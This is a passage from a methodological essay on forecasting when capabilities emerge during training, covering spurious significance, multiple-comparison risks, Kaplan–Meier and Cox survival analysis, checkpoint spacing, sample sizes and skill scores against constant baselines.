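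Ignoring this rule can produce extreme claims of statistical significance. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked two quantities in five grokking runs. One fell as the model's activations became concentrated in fewer directions, and the other rose as the activations came to match the frequencies used in modular addition. The correlation between the two quantities averaged −0.82, with a combined *p*-value below 10<sup>−168</sup>. Treating the roughly 140 evaluations in each run as independent gives a value of about that size. If each run is one observation, the evidence is that all five correlations were negative, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

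A correlation within a run also doesn't show that one quantity forecasts the other, because any two quantities that rise throughout training will correlate. For example, a quantity proportional to the number of steps has a correlation of 0.97 with one proportional to the square of that number, even if the two are unrelated. The useful comparison is across runs of the same configuration, with one alarm time and one event time for each run.

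Even that comparison can mislead when there are many indicators and few seeds. With five runs, an unrelated indicator has a 1 in 120 chance of putting the event times in exactly the right order. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads to test. If their scores were independent, the chance that at least one would rank the five runs perfectly by luck is

1 − (119/120)<sup>144</sup> ≈ 70%.

With ten runs, the chance falls to about 0.004%. Real heads aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide.

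Combining many alarms causes a similar problem. Wang simulated 12 unrelated signals and set each threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in two calibration runs. On new runs, individual signals had false-alarm rates of 4% to 58%, and at least one of the 12 went off in 98.5% of cases.

The design needs three separate groups of seeds. The experimenter would use the first to choose the indicator and threshold, the second to set the width of the interval, and the third to test the forecast. The complete rule would be published before the test group is trained.

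### Runs that have not reached the event

Some runs will end before reaching depth 16. The experimenter can still include them through *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Take ten imaginary runs. Four reach depth 16, at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. One crashes at step 35,000, and the other five reach step 60,000 without the event. The median of the four successes is 35,000 steps, but that says nothing about the other six runs. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* instead calculates, at each event, the share of the runs still waiting that do not have it:

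| Step | Runs still waiting | Events | Estimated share without the event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 40,000 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 50,000 | 6 | 1 | 57% |

The calculation includes the crashed run only up to step 35,000. An estimated 43% of runs reach depth 16 by step 60,000, so the median emergence time is later than 60,000 steps.

A *Cox model* can then test whether an indicator adds information. It describes the rate at which waiting runs reach the event as

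*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × e<sup>β*x*(*t* − Δ)</sup>.

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the rate shared by all runs of a configuration, *x* is the indicator, and Δ is the required lead time. If Δ is 5,000, the model can only use values logged at least 5,000 steps earlier. Each time a run reaches the event, the calculation compares its indicator with those of the other runs that have not reached it yet. If β is positive, runs with higher values tend to reach the event sooner. For example, if three runs remain, their indicators are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, their chances of being next are 67%, 24% and 9%. Censored runs contribute to every comparison until they end.

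This doesn't settle whether an unfinished run is late or will never succeed. One way to allow for both is to write the share of runs without the event as

*S*(*t*) = (1 − π) + π*S*<sub>1</sub>(*t*),

where π is the share that would eventually succeed and *S*<sub>1</sub> describes how long those runs take. If training stops while events are still occurring, many combinations of π and *S*<sub>1</sub> will fit the data about equally well. A few much longer runs would help. Alarms in censored runs also need separate reporting.

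### How often to take measurements

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is too coarse for a lead time of 975 steps. If the alarm can trigger anywhere between two checkpoints, an observer sees it 500 steps late on average, which leaves 475 steps of warning. The measured lead time is also always a multiple of 1,000 steps. A true lead of 975 steps would appear as 1,000 in most runs and 0 in the rest, while a true lead of 50 steps would still appear as 1,000 in about one run in 20.

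Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would also hide most of the differences between seeds. All 30 events in Howe's main experiment would have appeared at step 6,000, 7,000 or 8,000, so most of the runs could not be ranked.

A uniform interval is also inefficient if lead times grow with the time to emergence, as they did for induction. The experimenter could instead evaluate the model whenever the step count has increased by 1%, which is every 10 steps at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps at step 100,000. Going from step 1,000 to 150,000 would take about 500 evaluations, compared with 1,490 at a fixed interval of 100 steps. If state tracking emerged at step 20,000, a lead of 15% would span about 16 evaluations.

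### How many runs the design needs

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the forecaster needs 59 negative runs without an alarm, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is 4.8%. 58 runs are too few, since 0.95<sup>58</sup> is 5.1%. If one alarm occurs, the forecaster needs 93 runs.

Even a good rule could fail this test. A rule that raises false alarms in 1% of runs has only a 55% chance of raising none in 59 runs. Using 93 runs and allowing one false alarm would increase its chance of passing to 76%.

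The 59 runs should all be of one kind. If they were split equally among four kinds of blocked run, an experimenter who saw all the runs would notice a rule that always fails on one kind, but could easily miss a more moderate weakness. With about 15 runs of each kind and no alarms, the upper bound on the alarm rate for any one kind is still about 18%. Testing all four kinds separately would take 236 runs.

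Measuring coverage also takes many runs. If at most five of 50 events fall outside their intervals, we can be 95% confident that the true coverage is above 80%. Intervals with 90% coverage would pass this test about 62% of the time. Requiring proof of 90% coverage would be unreasonable, because intervals with exactly 90% coverage would almost always fail.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Choose the indicators | 20 with the event |
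| Set the interval's width | 20 with the event |
| Test the interval | 50 with the event |
| Test false alarms | 59 of each kind of blocked run |

If half of the ordinary runs reached depth 16, the first three groups would require 180 runs and the full design about 420. Howe trained 118 language models, but they had at most two layers. A first experiment could take less compute by using smaller models and forecasting only the event at depth 4, with one kind of blocked run.

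### Comparison with a constant prediction

For runs that reach the event, the simplest prediction from the configuration alone is the median emergence time of the calibration runs. One measure of how far a forecast improves on it is

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the constant).

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the constant is better.

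If the events in Howe's main experiment were spread evenly between steps 5,650 and 7,400, always predicting step 6,525 would be off by about 440 steps on average. If the lead times were spread evenly between 825 and 1,125 steps, predicting the event 975 steps after the alarm would be off by about 75 steps on average, which gives a skill of roughly 0.83.

The alarm looks much worse in the same comparison on modular addition. In the main set of runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics*, those with a weight decay of 1 grokked after 3,398 steps on average, with a spread of 361. The 95% confidence interval for the median lead time on the test runs was 142 to 2,426 steps. This interval comes from only four alarms, so its ends are probably close to the shortest and longest lead times. If so, a forecast of 1,068 steps after the alarm would miss by more than 900 steps in the runs with those lead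 times, and a constant prediction could easily do better. The comparison is approximate because the test runs included other settings.

Average error leaves out the runs that never succeed. To include them, the forecaster can state a probability at fixed times, such as the chance of reaching depth 16 within the next 15,000 steps. The competing prediction comes from the survival curve:

1 − *S*(*t* + 15,000) / *S*(*t*).

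In the ten imaginary runs, 80% are still waiting at step 35,000 and 57% at step 50,000. The survival curve gives a run that is still waiting at step 35,000 a 29% chance of success by step 50,000. Suppose the logged indicators raise the forecast to 70%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. The survival curve scores 0.51 and 0.08 in the same two cases. Comparing the two forecasts' average scores over all the test runs shows whether the indicators help.

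This baseline is stronger than a fixed date because it accounts for the time that has already passed. A forecaster would not beat it by learning only that runs that have gone a long time without tracking state will learn to do so late.

### Forecasting when there is only one run

A developer who trains a large model only once could still use small models to choose the indicators and estimate how far in advance the alarm goes off. The proportional rule for induction suggests that this lead time, expressed as a ratio, might stay the same under some changes in training, but nobody has measured the ratio for state tracking or tested whether it holds for much larger models.

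Another option is to copy a checkpoint and continue training it along several branches with different data orders. Wang used branches from shared checkpoints to study damage during fine-tuning. If an alarm goes off 84% of the way to the event, training six branches from that point to the event would take about as much compute as one run up to the event. The branches would show how much the remaining wait depends on the data order. One more branch, trained without text that requires state tracking, could serve as a negative run. But all the branches share the same early training, so they can't show how often the alarm would go off in runs with new seeds.

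A single run can also contain many events. The model might learn to follow stories before programs, or short sequences before long ones. If an indicator accurately predicted the earlier events, a developer would have some reason to trust it for the later ones. But these events share a seed, and the later ones may depend on a different mechanism.

Public training logs address the single-run problem by letting a forecaster learn from many unrelated runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models receive the first 20% of a training run, its configuration, a description of the experiment and the training code, then predict the rest of the run and state their uncertainty. But an early excerpt may contain no useful sign of a sudden change. An alarm that appears 84% of the way to an event falls within the first 20% of the run only if the event occurs in the first 24%.

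Public models with several seeds could help test indicators before anyone uses them on a large run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) released 1,314 checkpoints, an average of 73 per run, from six seeds each of a transformer, a state-space model and another recurrent architecture. Six seeds are enough to reject some bad indicators if the models learn the capability at all, but far too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

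A developer with one large run can still publish an interval before the event. But one result couldn't show whether intervals described as having 90% coverage actually have it, because an interval with 50% coverage would also contain the event half the time. Estimating coverage would require forecasts from many large runs, all made with the same rule and published whether or not they were correct.
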